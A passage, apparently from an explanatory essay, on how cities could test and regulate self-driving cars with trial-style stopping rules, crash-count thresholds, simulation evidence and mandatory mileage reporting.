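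The comparison with drug trials supports one of the critic's concerns. Pedestrians near an experimental car, unlike patients in a drug trial, have not agreed to take part in the test. That is a reason to start small and to decide in advance what would end the experiment.

Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies, scheduled reviews by safety boards, and rules that change as evidence arrives. For example, a city could let a company drive 10 million miles and allow it to expand only if its cars have 27 or fewer injury crashes. Human drivers would have about 38 over that distance, by Waymo's baseline. Cars with the same injury crash rate as human drivers would pass about 4% of the time, and cars with half that rate would pass about 97%.

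Under this rule, permission to expand would be strong evidence of superiority. If an outsider initially thought the cars were equally likely to have as many injury crashes as human drivers or half as many, a pass would raise the probability that they were safer from 50% to about 96%. This evidence comes from the rule and the published count, so permission from a city that let every company expand would not provide it.

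The rule would protect much less against deaths. Ten million death-free miles would show only that the cars were less than about 27 times as deadly as human drivers. After 50 million, the limit would fall to 5.5 times. Starting small mainly helps by limiting the harm while that uncertainty lasts. Cars ten times as deadly as human drivers would kill about one person in 10 million miles, but about 30 over the distance Waymo has now driven.

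Simulation can provide some of the missing evidence. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But the reconstructions were all based on crashes that people had already had, so they couldn't include one that only a machine would cause, such as when the Cruise taxi pulled over with a woman underneath it.

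A stopping rule also has to account for repeated checks. If the city ran a new test each month, and a car that was safe enough had a 5% chance of failing each one by bad luck, the car would probably fail at least once within 14 months. Medical trials deal with this by requiring stronger evidence at the early checks. Cities could do the same and still reserve the right to stop at once for an obvious fault.

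None of these studies is possible without mileage data. Teoh and colleagues recommend that regulators require every company to report its mileage by month and location, and whether a person was supervising. They also found that reading crash reports by hand will become impossible as fleets grow, so companies would have to record injuries and damage in the same standard form that the police use.
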